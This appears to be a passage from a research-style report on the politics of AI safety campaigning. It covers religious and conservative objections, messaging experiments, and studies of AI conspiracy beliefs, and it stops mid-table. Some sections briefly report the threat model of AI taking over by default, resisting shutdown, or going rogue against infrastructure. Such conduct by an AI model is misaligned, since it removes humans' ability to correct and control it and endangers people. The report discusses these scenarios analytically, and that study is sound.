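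Allen's objection is religious. He describes himself as a heterodox Christian and told Woolf that building AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. He thinks developers first make an image of the human mind and then try to make something greater, "a de facto God". He connects this with transhumanism, which he thinks is common among Silicon Valley's leaders and sets human invention above God's creation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, considers the image-of-God argument the central issue for the right. Both objections would remain even if developers could keep a superintelligence under control.

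Allen has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin. He told Transformer that he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on, even if they were exaggerated. AI safety campaigners might welcome his support for a ban on superintelligence, but it doesn't mean he agrees with them about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) makes the same point about the AI safety movement's new allies in general.

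### Maginnis's objection

Robert Maginnis, a retired army lieutenant colonel, is a senior fellow at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation. A week after the Humans First letter, he wrote in the council's publication, The Washington Stand, that the letter's signatories were right about the danger but wrong about the remedy.

Maginnis agrees that a few companies control too much of America's digital infrastructure, and that their leaders talk as though technical expertise entitled them to reshape society. He also accepts that the use of AI for bioweapons or cyberwarfare threatens national security. But he thinks giving Washington power over AI would make the danger worse, because people increasingly get knowledge from AI systems, and an official who can approve or reject those systems has influence over speech, information and politics. Each new president would inherit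 that power, whatever their party.

Maginnis draws his evidence from cases that conservatives remember well. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general found that the tax authority, the IRS, had singled out conservative groups for extra scrutiny. Maginnis says there were 292 such groups and that many waited years for decisions. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors in the FBI's applications to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. Maginnis also points to China, where the state uses AI to watch its citizens and to control religious and ethnic minorities. He wants America to beat China without copying the Chinese government's relationship with technology.

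Maginnis also gives the argument a biblical basis. In the Book of Daniel, King Nebuchadnezzar orders his subjects to bow to a golden statue. Maginnis says the real issue was compelled allegiance to a central authority, and he sees a similar temptation in trusting a system because experts say it knows best. He applies Psalm 146's warning against trusting in princes equally to billionaires, bureaucracies and algorithms. Unlike Thiel, he bases his case on ordinary human sinfulness rather than a coming Antichrist.

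The IRS case is a good precedent because the agency had a legitimate job, checking whether groups qualified for tax-exempt status, and could do harm simply by taking too long. An agency that approved AI models could punish a company in the same way, by asking for one more test. An inspector general later found that the IRS had also singled out some left-leaning groups, which weakens the story of a campaign against conservatives but supports Maginnis's broader point that anyone could become the target.

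In June the government made Anthropic withdraw its models, which illustrates the problem. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since the winter over military uses of its AI. Officials may have had excellent security reasons, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they did.

Maginnis's own remedies are much vaguer. He lists transparency, accountability, constitutional restraint, parental authority and local influence. These might do a lot to curb a chatbot that flatters teenagers, but they would do much less to stop a model from helping a stranger make a virus, since parents can't protect their children from an epidemic by supervising what happens at home.

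### The campaigners' reply

The letter and Kremer's interviews support a reply to Maginnis, which starts with the point that company executives already have the power he fears. The signatories objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public without safeguards or accountability. If the government stays out, executives whom voters can't remove will decide which models are safe to release.

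Campaigners also compare AI to aircraft and nuclear materials, which the government has supervised for decades without using that authority to take over the country. This is a fair reply to the claim that any approval power leads to tyranny, but the comparison is weaker on speech, because AI models answer questions about abortion and elections. Campaigners could strengthen it by proposing a test limited to defined dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, and by letting companies appeal to a court.

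Kremer also believes that ordinary people can control the politicians. "I know the president can be moved on issues," she told Transformer. Yet in the same interview she said that technology companies had "bought off everybody in Washington DC" and built a moat around the White House. If she is right, the companies would also try to buy the officials who test their models, so her best argument for acting against the companies is also a reason to doubt the agency she wants.

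The same distrust that leads people to believe a warning about AI can also lead them to reject the proposed remedy. Suppose a woman in Ohio thinks that powerful people lie when money is at stake. She will readily accept that an AI company would hide a dangerous test result. But when a campaigner proposes a federal office to check the tests, she wonders who will run it, which party will appoint them and who will employ them afterwards. Pew's findings on confidence in the government suggest that there may be many people like her.

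This also helps explain why the populists won in 2025 and found 2026 harder. The moratorium would have protected technology companies by increasing federal power over the states, so people who distrusted either the companies or the federal government had a reason to oppose it. The Humans First letter asked people who distrusted both to give the federal government authority over the companies.

Some remedies require less trust in government. A law can let injured people sue an AI company, which leaves the decision to a judge and jury. Legislators can also pass specific prohibitions that give officials little discretion, or keep the power in the states. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes liability for developers, which Maginnis could probably accept. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. People who distrust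 government need to accept some control in advance, especially for the worst risks.

People on the left have raised a similar objection. Spitfire News pointed out that if the coalition won a federal law soon, the Trump administration would enforce it, and that officials such as Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, would enforce state laws. At the Manhattan town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked about fear of mass surveillance. The organisers also encouraged them to support a Florida bill requiring a parent's permission for children's chatbot accounts. Spitfire News argued that companies would probably have to check everyone's identity to comply with it.

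### What the alliance can win

The best argument for working with Bannon and Kremer is that they can reach people and politicians whom AI researchers can't. Bannon and Davis had direct access to Trump, a large audience and something to offer Blackburn. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf he couldn't remember another recent defeat of that kind for the technology industry. Weingarten made the case from the left. Her teachers' union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but she thought lawmakers would get nervous if it joined with other unions, churches and people from the opposing party.

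Steinhauser recommended Kremer for Humans First because she could get people to turn out. "She's a woman of action, she inspires others to take action," he said. Her long record of loyalty to Trump also makes it hard to dismiss her as his enemy. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, an apparently anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the populist movement would grow whatever AI safety advocates did, so they should accept some ideological discomfort and work with it.

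The coalition's members agree less on details. On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the technology industry at a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Sanders then asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. A country can restrict sales to a rival and still sign a treaty with it, but China may be less willing to let inspectors into its data centers if the United States has just cut it off from American chips.

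### What the alliance can cost

Kremer was one of the first to promote the theory that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, and she was a leading denier of Trump's defeat in 2020. A Humans First spokesman told Transformer that she had merely asked questions about voting irregularities and the origins of COVID-19. Her record could still damage the AI risk argument. Most people can't check a claim about what a future AI system will do, so they judge it partly by whether the speaker has been right before. Opponents can also point to her record instead of answering the argument.

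Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of a pro-industry political group, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille and said nobody was better at "rallying people to extreme causes". Kremer didn't take part in the attack on the Capitol.

Progressives have reason to stay away too. Before the New Jersey protest, some prospective participants emailed Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, because they worried that Humans First also stood for white nationalism, immigration raids and attacks on women's rights. The group's new call for visa restrictions may trouble other potential allies, including foreign researchers who work on AI safety in the United States.

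Critics on the right have attacked the campaign over its funding and its links to the left. The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued in Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared an essay by Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play", and that Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". Musk had been an early backer of the Future of Life Institute, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development*. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien attacked Humans First for organising its data center protests through a left-wing network.

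The charge is partly true, because the Center for AI Safety founded the group and lent it money. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which is rooted in effective altruism and largely funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. Kremer says Humans First has taken nothing from Moskovitz and that she doesn't know him, which can both be true even if his money helped the group indirectly.

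But the source of the loan doesn't show that the supporters are fake. Allen was criticising AI on War Room before Humans First existed, and Bannon's listeners were calling senators in 2025. One critic claimed, apparently wrongly, that a photograph of Humans First protesters was AI-generated. The group could answer much of the suspicion by publishing the size of the loan and the names of its other funders.

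These attacks probably contributed to the decision to drop the liberal wing, according to Transformer. Kremer's explanation is practical: left and right speak differently to their supporters, and a leader needs those supporters' trust. The change didn't silence the critics on the right, and because of it the group lost Allen, its best-known advocate of working across party lines. This suggests that people with opposed politics can sign a joint statement or appear at the same event more easily than they can belong to the same organisation.

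At the New Jersey protest, however, the alliance's reputation seemed to matter little. More than 30 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, protested in the rain and wildfire smoke. Spaziani had learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer helped organise the January 6 rally. Most of the others knew little about Humans First except its name. The protesters may have been the people least likely to be put off, since anyone who had read about Kremer and objected could have stayed at home.

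## Attempts to fit the argument to conservative and Christian audiences

Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer already had conservative followings when they took up AI. Most AI safety campaigners don't, so some have tried to put their argument in terms conservatives or Christians already care about. These campaigners have published little about whether this changed anyone's mind. Experiments on AI messages provide better evidence of persuasion, though the participants weren't chosen for their faith or distrust.

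### Miller's speech to national conservatives

In early September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who later signed the Humans First letter, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. In the published text, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Miller wrote that most AI safety campaigners lean left and seemed to be ignoring possible allies on the right.

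Miller told the audience that superintelligence was "a false god" that would ruin their survival, education, work, marriages and religion. He covered survival briefly, saying that developers don't understand how their systems work and have no idea how to make them serve human interests. He had found many people strangely unconcerned about extinction because it seemed speculative or distant, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived.

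In that future, AI tutors would teach children the secular and left-wing values of Silicon Valley. Superintelligent systems would take every job, including any new ones, because they would learn the work faster than people could. Families would live on welfare, and artificial partners would make human ones seem unworthy of marriage. Miller compared these systems to immigrants who multiply quickly and never assimilate, and said conservatives who wanted strong borders were neglecting their "digital borders". He said AI developers were mostly atheists trying to build a god to replace the one they had rejected.

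Miller wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence and the public to treat the developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He expected some listeners to object that China would then build it first. He answered that two countries racing towards the same cliff both do best by stopping, so neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban. This works only if both governments believe that superintelligence would be disastrous for them. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would still have a strong reason to build one in secret.

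Some of the arguments Miller adapted for conservatives also support a different remedy, which is to build AI that serves conservative values. A mother who objects to the values of an AI tutor might be satisfied with one that taught Christian values, and a company could sell it to her. Miller advises a matchmaking company that uses AI to help people marry, though he stresses that its software is narrow. His arguments about survival and jobs don't have this weakness, because a superintelligence with conservative values could still put everyone out of work.

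He also exaggerated how far experts agree. He said almost everyone in AI understood that building superintelligence would be like playing Russian roulette and disagreed only about the number of bullets. One bullet in six chambers means a 17% chance of death. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16%, so a minority must have been much more worried. Some researchers may have given low figures because they doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence. Still, a listener who already suspected experts of exaggerating could take the survey as confirmation.

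Miller thought the speech had been "pretty successful". He reported good questions, many conversations over the three days, and an interview with Joe Allen of Bannon's War Room. These are his own impressions, and interested people are the most likely to stay behind and ask questions. Other speakers also criticised AI, including Senator Josh Hawley, who talked about unemployment, so part of the audience may already have agreed with Miller.

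The response on LessWrong, the forum that Singler studied, was less favourable. Kaj Sotala, a user there, had expected to praise a talk that addressed conservatives in their own language, but he found that much of it was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed rationalists, as members of the LessWrong community call themselves, among those who saw superintelligence as a new saviour. Sotala thought sympathetic listeners would discount many of the people who had worked hardest to understand the danger.

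Miller replied that regulation and treaties weren't enough, and that campaigners' main social power was moral stigma. He saw no chance that technical safety research would slow AI down, and said companies often used it to look responsible while they kept building. The two men disagreed about who counted as an ally, as well as about tone. Turning conservatives against safety researchers would do little harm to Miller's cause if their work mostly helps companies look responsible, but it could do a great deal of harm if governments need those researchers to test AI systems and explain the results.

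Miller's own speech gives Sotala's objection some support. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create the technology, and the heads of the AI companies as evidence that extinction was a real possibility. An audience that learned to shun everyone who had built AI would have less reason to believe them. It might also dismiss an engineer who resigned from an AI company to warn the public.

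### A chatbot meant to be the Antichrist

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum tried a more direct appeal to Christians. The author was an agnostic, raised Christian, who remembered the Book of Revelation as terrifying. The author used Character.AI, a service for making chatbots with invented personalities, to create a chatbot meant to match the Antichrist, understood as a figure who falsely claims to be Jesus. The author thought this would quickly win Christian support for AI regulation, and hoped the Vatican would warn its priests. The chatbot didn't work reliably even as a demonstration, since a later visitor reported getting Jesus instead of the Antichrist.

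Christian readers of the forum advised against it. One, who had grown up evangelical and become Catholic, said that hearing about AI risk this way would have made them take it less seriously. This reader argued that anyone can claim to be Jesus, so a chatbot that does so proves nothing. To them, the claim sounded like a conspiracy theory or the beginnings of a cult. They thought some evangelicals might accept it, but that more had learned to resist such claims after seeing them spread through their own communities. The reader also thought it dishonest to manipulate religious beliefs one doesn't share, and expected thoughtful Christians to notice.

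A second Christian said that believers who study the end times already have detailed expectations. Many expect a battle between God and a personal Satan, and an AI that kills people would seem to them more like a giant meteor. Another reader doubted that people who didn't yet see superhuman AI as a credible threat could see it as the Antichrist. The author thanked the first critic and promised to seriously consider dropping the idea.

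Christians who read an effective altruist forum are hardly typical, and a few comments can't establish how most evangelicals would react. But Billet and colleagues' findings on belief in a divine cause also suggest that the idea was a poor one. A campaigner who persuades a churchgoer that AI is part of God's plan for the last days may make her more frightened but less willing to support drastic controls. Campaigners would also be competing with Peter Thiel, whose Antichrist is the person who offers to regulate AI, and a ruler who promises safety is closer to the traditional deceiver than a chatbot is.

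### Courses for churches and mosques

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and AI and Faith, a network of religious and technical experts, have taken a slower approach. In October 2025 they launched Religious Voices and Responsible AI, a project to write study courses for evangelical Christians and American Muslims. IST (2025) said that many clergy wanted to address AI but lacked good materials suited to their communities.

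The project's website, AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, now offers both courses for free. Each has a discussion leader's guide and five units that take one to two hours each. The Christian version also includes videos that consider ethical questions through scripture. Miller told his audience what to conclude, but in the last unit of these courses, participants decide how to apply what they have learned. The organisers expect members of the same group to choose differently.

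The organisers do mean to discuss loss of control. IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) lists among the project's subjects the control of AI systems and the danger of "placing undue hope in systems we do not fully understand". The quoted phrase is a good example of adapting the argument honestly, because it can be read correctly both by an engineer as a warning about unreliable software and by a pastor as a warning about idolatry.

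Elizabeth Vish and Fatima Faisal Khan, who work on the project, belong to a church and a Muslim community respectively. In *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026), they wrote that Pope Leo's phrase "digital sobriety", meaning restraint in using technology, made sense in both traditions. Khan connected it with Islamic practices of intention and restraint, and Vish with the Christian idea of guarding one's mind. But they noted that the phrase presents AI as a matter of personal choice, when AI also requires national and global policy. Like the followers of the Lakewood rabbis, a congregation could learn to use chatbots sparingly and still have no opinion on whether companies should build a superintelligence.

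Few results are available yet. The pilots had about four months at most, because Vish and Khan were still looking forward to them at the end of June 2026 and the finished courses were online by early November. According to the site, which names seven of the eight local partners, participants included churches in San Jose and Pasadena, a mosque in Oakland and the IMAN Center in Kirkland, Washington. Feedback from the pilots also helped determine the recommended length of the sessions, according to the site. That is useful to organisers, but it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs about AI changed. IST chose these regions partly because they are close to major technology hubs, so even good results might not carry over to a church in rural Arkansas.

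### A message test without the messengers

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a test of how voters respond to statements about AI. The institute surveyed almost 6,200 people in a national sample and larger samples from six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Respondents read five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

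| Hidden speaker | What the statement claimed | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and create systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against "the working man", serves a rich elite and undermines America | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science | 38% |
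| David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Leo and Hawley than with one by Andreessen. But voters didn't know that Leo's statement came from him, so the 60% figure is not evidence that the pope is a persuasive messenger on AI. Those who agreed may include some of the white evangelicals who view him unfavourably.

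The test doesn't isolate the effect of any one idea either, because the statements differ in several ways. Leo asks developers to behave morally, which someone who loves AI could also support. Hawley combines claims about workers, elites and the nation, and a voter who agreed only with the one about workers had no clear way to answer. Andreessen makes one of the strongest claims possible for any technology, and 31% disagreed with it, almost as many as agreed. Leo's statement may have come first mainly because voters had to accept the least to agree with it. None of the five statements mentioned extinction or AI that escapes control.

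Researchers would have to vary speaker and content independently, because if Leo's name always appeared with his sentence, they couldn't tell which of the two voters had responded to. They could randomly give each voter either Leo's sentence or a warning about loss of control, and randomly attribute it to Leo, Hawley, a computer scientist or nobody. They could then measure the effect of the messenger by comparing voters who read the same sentence under different names, and the effect of the content by comparing voters who read different sentences under the same name. They could also see whether the effect of a warning depends on who gives it, for example if evangelicals accept it from Hawley but reject it from a computer scientist.

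Toscano and Stone used this kind of design in another part of the survey. They described a candidate for Congress, randomly varying the candidate's party and one position on AI, and asked voters whether the position made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports about changing their vote deserve some scepticism. A party label is also a much weaker cue than a pastor or politician the voter has trusted for years.

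The survey's questions about liability may be more useful to campaigners. Toscano and Stone asked whether companies should face major fines in several situations. Nationally, voters were about as likely to say yes if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant (69%) as if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%). Supporting a fine for an accident doesn't mean expecting the accident to happen.

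### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Anyone adapting the message has to decide whether to mention extinction. Critics of the extinction argument often say it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. If they are right, a pastor who preached about superintelligence might make parents less careful about their children's use of chatbots.

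*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The experiments randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a small but fairly consistent effect.

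Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Even after reading about catastrophe, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

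The result concerns what individuals worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Even if a churchgoer can worry about both chatbots and extinction, a senator with time for only one AI bill has to choose which of them to address.

Hoes and Gilardi also varied the headlines but not the messenger. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the comparison. This was sensible for their purpose, but many people in distrustful communities would turn away from that style, and some might believe a warning less because of it. They balanced their samples by ideology and gender but didn't publish results broken down by religion or trust in institutions.

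### The Harvard audience

At the Harvard event in March 2026, attendees' mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which seems to show a much larger effect, but respondents chose from broad ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The median jumped 20 points when a few people near the middle of the group moved up one range.

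Both researchers who reported the survey took part in the event. Nate Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the book under discussion, and Greg Kestin led the conversation and put counterarguments to him. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous.

Before the talk, 93% of the attendees agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates a student association surveyed in 2024. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though opinion may have changed in the two years between the surveys, and only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates.

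A distrustful audience might start with different estimates and also respond differently to the talk. Someone who thinks scientists exaggerate to win funding might hear Soares speak and lower her estimate. But she would be unlikely to attend a Harvard science lecture, and if she did, she might leave early or ignore the survey. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered it both times. The survey also didn't ask about religion, politics or trust, so the researchers can't check how any sceptics in the room reacted. The newcomers, whose estimates rose most, were the closest the event came to a fresh audience, but there were only about 15 of them, and they too had chosen to come.

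### When adapting a message becomes dishonest

A campaigner can honestly choose which true reasons to give each audience. For example, she can talk to parents about chatbots and to truck drivers about jobs. She can also argue from beliefs she doesn't hold, as long as she says she doesn't hold them. A secular researcher could tell Southern Baptists that their own teaching on the image of God gives them a reason to keep people in charge of AI, and they could judge whether she had understood it. The Antichrist chatbot was different because it was an attempt to use a religious claim to frighten Christians into supporting a policy.

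Miller's speech is harder to judge. Another forum reader asked him whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism or was only speaking as if he shared the audience's fears. Miller answered that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He did not object to modest genetic improvement of humans, but he opposed the kind of transhumanism that welcomes machines replacing humanity. His conservatism and his fear of superintelligence appear sincere. But listeners who heard him call developers apostates to "our faith" would probably have taken him for a believer, and might have trusted him more because of it.

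Funders can also influence what religious groups say about AI. The Future of Life Institute paid for the church and mosque courses, and its *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* offered up to $1.5 million more in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The winners include evangelical, Catholic, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and Hindu projects. Applicants had to name moral red lines for AI. They could choose their own, but the institute gave as an example the 2025 evangelical letter's rejection of smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. A group that saw nothing wrong with building superintelligence would have had little chance of a grant. The winners may be sincere, but their agreement is weak evidence that their traditions reached the same conclusion independently. The institute publishes its grants, so churchgoers can take the funding into account.

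Leaving things out can mislead people too. Secure AI Now, which invites clergy to join a coalition and offers an eight-week church study, tells them that it is about human dignity, "not a policy alignment". A pastor could reasonably join on that basis, but the organisers would need to ask him again before using his name to support a particular bill. Similarly, a campaigner whose real aim is to ban superintelligence might talk to a church only about protecting children, because she expects extinction to sound absurd. Members who later discovered her aim could feel used, and those who already distrusted outsiders would have another reason to. Hiding her aim might also have gained her little, since Hoes and Gilardi's results give no strong reason to fear that talk of extinction would make parents care less about their children's safety.

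## When AI warnings meet conspiracy beliefs

Campaigners who take AI warnings to distrustful audiences may also encourage the belief that somebody is secretly plotting against the public. The warnings resemble conspiracy theories in some ways, and they probably attract some people who already believe in one. It is much less certain that they create new conspiracy beliefs. The best experiments suggest they could, but participants read about a shopping app and a banking chatbot rather than superintelligence.

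A few months after ChatGPT appeared, RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) predicted conspiracy theories about AI. It pointed out that large technology companies had developed most AI, and that the same companies, the military, the police and the tax authority often used it. Many Americans already distrusted these institutions, so people who suspected a plot could easily cast them as the plotters.

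### The autonomy experiments

In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) used a survey and three experiments, with 1,897 participants in all, to test which features of AI make people suspect a plot. They concentrated on autonomy, which is how far a system can operate without human instructions, and "interdependence", their term for how far a system's interests match those of its users. VU Amsterdam's press summary, *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), describes interdependence as dependence on human control, which is a different idea.

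In the survey of 300 Americans, those who thought AI was more autonomous believed more strongly in AI conspiracies (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought it shared human interests believed in them less (−0.19). Belief in these conspiracies was not clearly related to how intelligent people thought AI was.

In the first experiment, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a fictional AI that recommends products in a shopping app. The researchers randomly varied whether ShopWise needed instructions from its users, and whether it served the users' interests or the developers'. Participants then rated five statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), including one that governments or corporations used ShopWise to collect personal information "in order to control society". The second experiment replaced ShopWise with a bank's chatbot, and the third returned to ShopWise with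 participants in the United States and China. The table shows average agreement with the conspiracy statements.

| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI works without it | AI serves users | AI serves its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US (400 people) | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Bank chatbot, US (400) | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China (797) | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

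Across the three experiments, autonomy accounted for about 9%, 3% and 5% of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained, and shared interests for 3%, 3% and 6%. Both effects were modest but appeared every time. In the last experiment, whose interests the app served affected Americans' answers much less (about 1%) than Chinese participants' (14%). All the averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant doubted there was a plot even after reading the more worrying descriptions.

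The results matter to anyone who warns about loss of control, because that argument depends on AI having both of the suspicious features. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, explained that he expects AI to take over by default, "not because superintelligent AI will hate humans", but because it could pursue its goals better without them. Such an AI acts without instructions and has interests that differ from ours.

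But a warning about superintelligence might not have the same effect as a description of ShopWise. The descriptions of autonomy involved possible invasions of privacy, so a participant who then suspected somebody of collecting personal data was partly inferring this from the text. People who had read that ShopWise put its developers first also had some reason to suspect a company. Someone who hears that an AI system might escape from a laboratory gets no hint that anybody planned it.

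Zhao and colleagues think these features raise suspicion by making AI seem threatening to society. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. In the first experiment, with the shopping app, it held for autonomy but not for shared interests, while with the chatbot it held only for shared interests. Their pooled analysis supports it for both, although the published table seems to have the two labels swapped.

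If threat does cause the suspicion, a warning might do less harm when it comes with a believable remedy. There is some evidence for this from research on natural disasters. Zhao's 2026 doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, found that a high risk of disaster increased conspiracy beliefs especially when people's capacity to cope was low. VU Amsterdam therefore advises governments to communicate clearly and be visibly prepared. That would be hard to do in a community that has little confidence in the government, since people there may see a new AI agency as part of the threat.

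### A scale that can count safety claims as conspiracy beliefs

To learn whether warnings encourage conspiracy beliefs, researchers have to measure those beliefs separately from ordinary concern about AI, and existing questionnaires don't do this well.

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale with 788 people in Turkey. The participants were 25 years old on average and found the survey through internet forums and social media. The researchers wrote 49 statements, dropped five because experts advised it, and removed others that fitted the statistical pattern poorly, which left 30. Eight are about global control, five about disinformation, seven about human labour and intelligence, five about the arms race and world peace, and five about personal relationships. Participants rate each statement from 1 to 5.

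One of the original 49 items was "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans." Many AI safety researchers would agree with this, since it is roughly what they are trying to prevent. The statement involves no plotters or secrets, so it doesn't meet the study's description of a conspiracy theory as belief in a secret and harmful plan. The main article doesn't say whether this item is one of the final 30.

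Another statement in the questionnaire was that only "a handful of humans" would be the power behind an AI-controlled world order. The campaign site Keep The Future Human warns that "a handful of massive private companies" are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at almost any mental task. This claim is about the companies' present position, and anyone can check it. But a reader who agreed with it and worried about where the race might lead could easily agree with the questionnaire statement too.

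The results also suggest that the scale picks up ordinary worry. Women averaged 3.73 and men 3.56, both above the midpoint of 3, so either most of these young people believed in AI conspiracies or many of the statements didn't require such a belief. Agreement was highest on relationships and the arms race, and lowest on global control. A participant could strongly disagree with all eight statements about global control, strongly agree with the other 22 and still average 3.93. People with graduate education scored higher than those who had only finished high school, which is less surprising if the scale measures concern than if it measures conspiracy belief.

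Scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.65 with anxiety about AI replacing jobs, and 0.51 with a general measure of conspiracy beliefs, which includes a statement about hidden evidence of aliens. Mixing safety claims into the scale would probably increase the first correlation, because people who were worried about AI would score high on both questionnaires. It would probably reduce the second, because an engineer who expects AI to escape control but doesn't believe the claim about aliens would score high on the AI scale and low on the general one. A correlation of 0.51 is substantial even so, and the scale seems to measure some real conspiracy belief, but we can't tell how much without separating the safety claims from the conspiracy claims.

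The survey by Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem. Five of its ten statements described plots by people and five described plots by AI, and the researchers combined the two sets because the correlation between them was 0.78. One statement about people was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly and violate their privacy, which a human rights lawyer could accept on the evidence from Xinjiang. This overlap with legitimate concerns doesn't account for the experimental results, because participants were rating statements about ShopWise, an invented shopping app. But if researchers replaced ShopWise with a superintelligence and kept the statements about AI controlling humanity, anyone persuaded by a safety warning would automatically score higher on conspiracy belief.

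### Conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI

People with a stronger conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots, tend to have more negative attitudes towards AI. *Attitudes Towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) reports this link in a study of personality traits that might explain why some people like AI and others don't. The 298 participants took personality tests and completed the ATTARI-12, a 12-item questionnaire developed for the research, which covers what people think and feel about AI and how they expect to behave towards it. Younger and more agreeable participants had more positive attitudes.

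In *Attitude Towards AI*, Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 281 people in Britain and 281 in the Arab world. People who believed in conspiracy theories tended to fear AI more, as did people who felt that outside forces control their lives. People tended to be less afraid if they thought they could get explanations of AI's decisions.

AI warnings probably attract some conspiracy believers, but this evidence is indirect. Neither study measured whether people believed humans could lose control of AI, and a person can hate AI because of surveillance or job losses without believing that. Fear of AI could also lead to conspiracy belief, rather than result from it, as the work on threat suggests.

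Conspiracy theories may in turn change how people understand AI. In four preregistered experiments with 2,201 participants, Zhao exposed some of them to AI conspiracy theories and measured how much they attributed human characteristics to AI. The first experiment found no clear effect, but the later ones found one, and in the fourth it persisted after participants had interacted with an AI system. This could make the loss-of-control argument harder to explain. Someone who pictures AI as a person with motives might hear that it could resist shutdown and conclude that it hates us, which Kokotajlo doesn't think.

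### Two claims side by side

The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, provides a good example of a conspiracy claim about AI. The society has warned since the 1950s of a secret plan for world government, and Dragu argues in *AI* that "globalists" will use AI to complete it. The table compares this claim with Kokotajlo's.

| | Loss-of-control claim | Conspiracy claim |
|---|---|---|
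| Claim | AI systems may take over and wipe out humanity | Globalists are using AI to build a world government |
| Who causes the harm | A system that its makers can't control | A group of powerful people |
| Intent | The makers want a useful product, and the system pursues some other goal | The group wants to rule the world |
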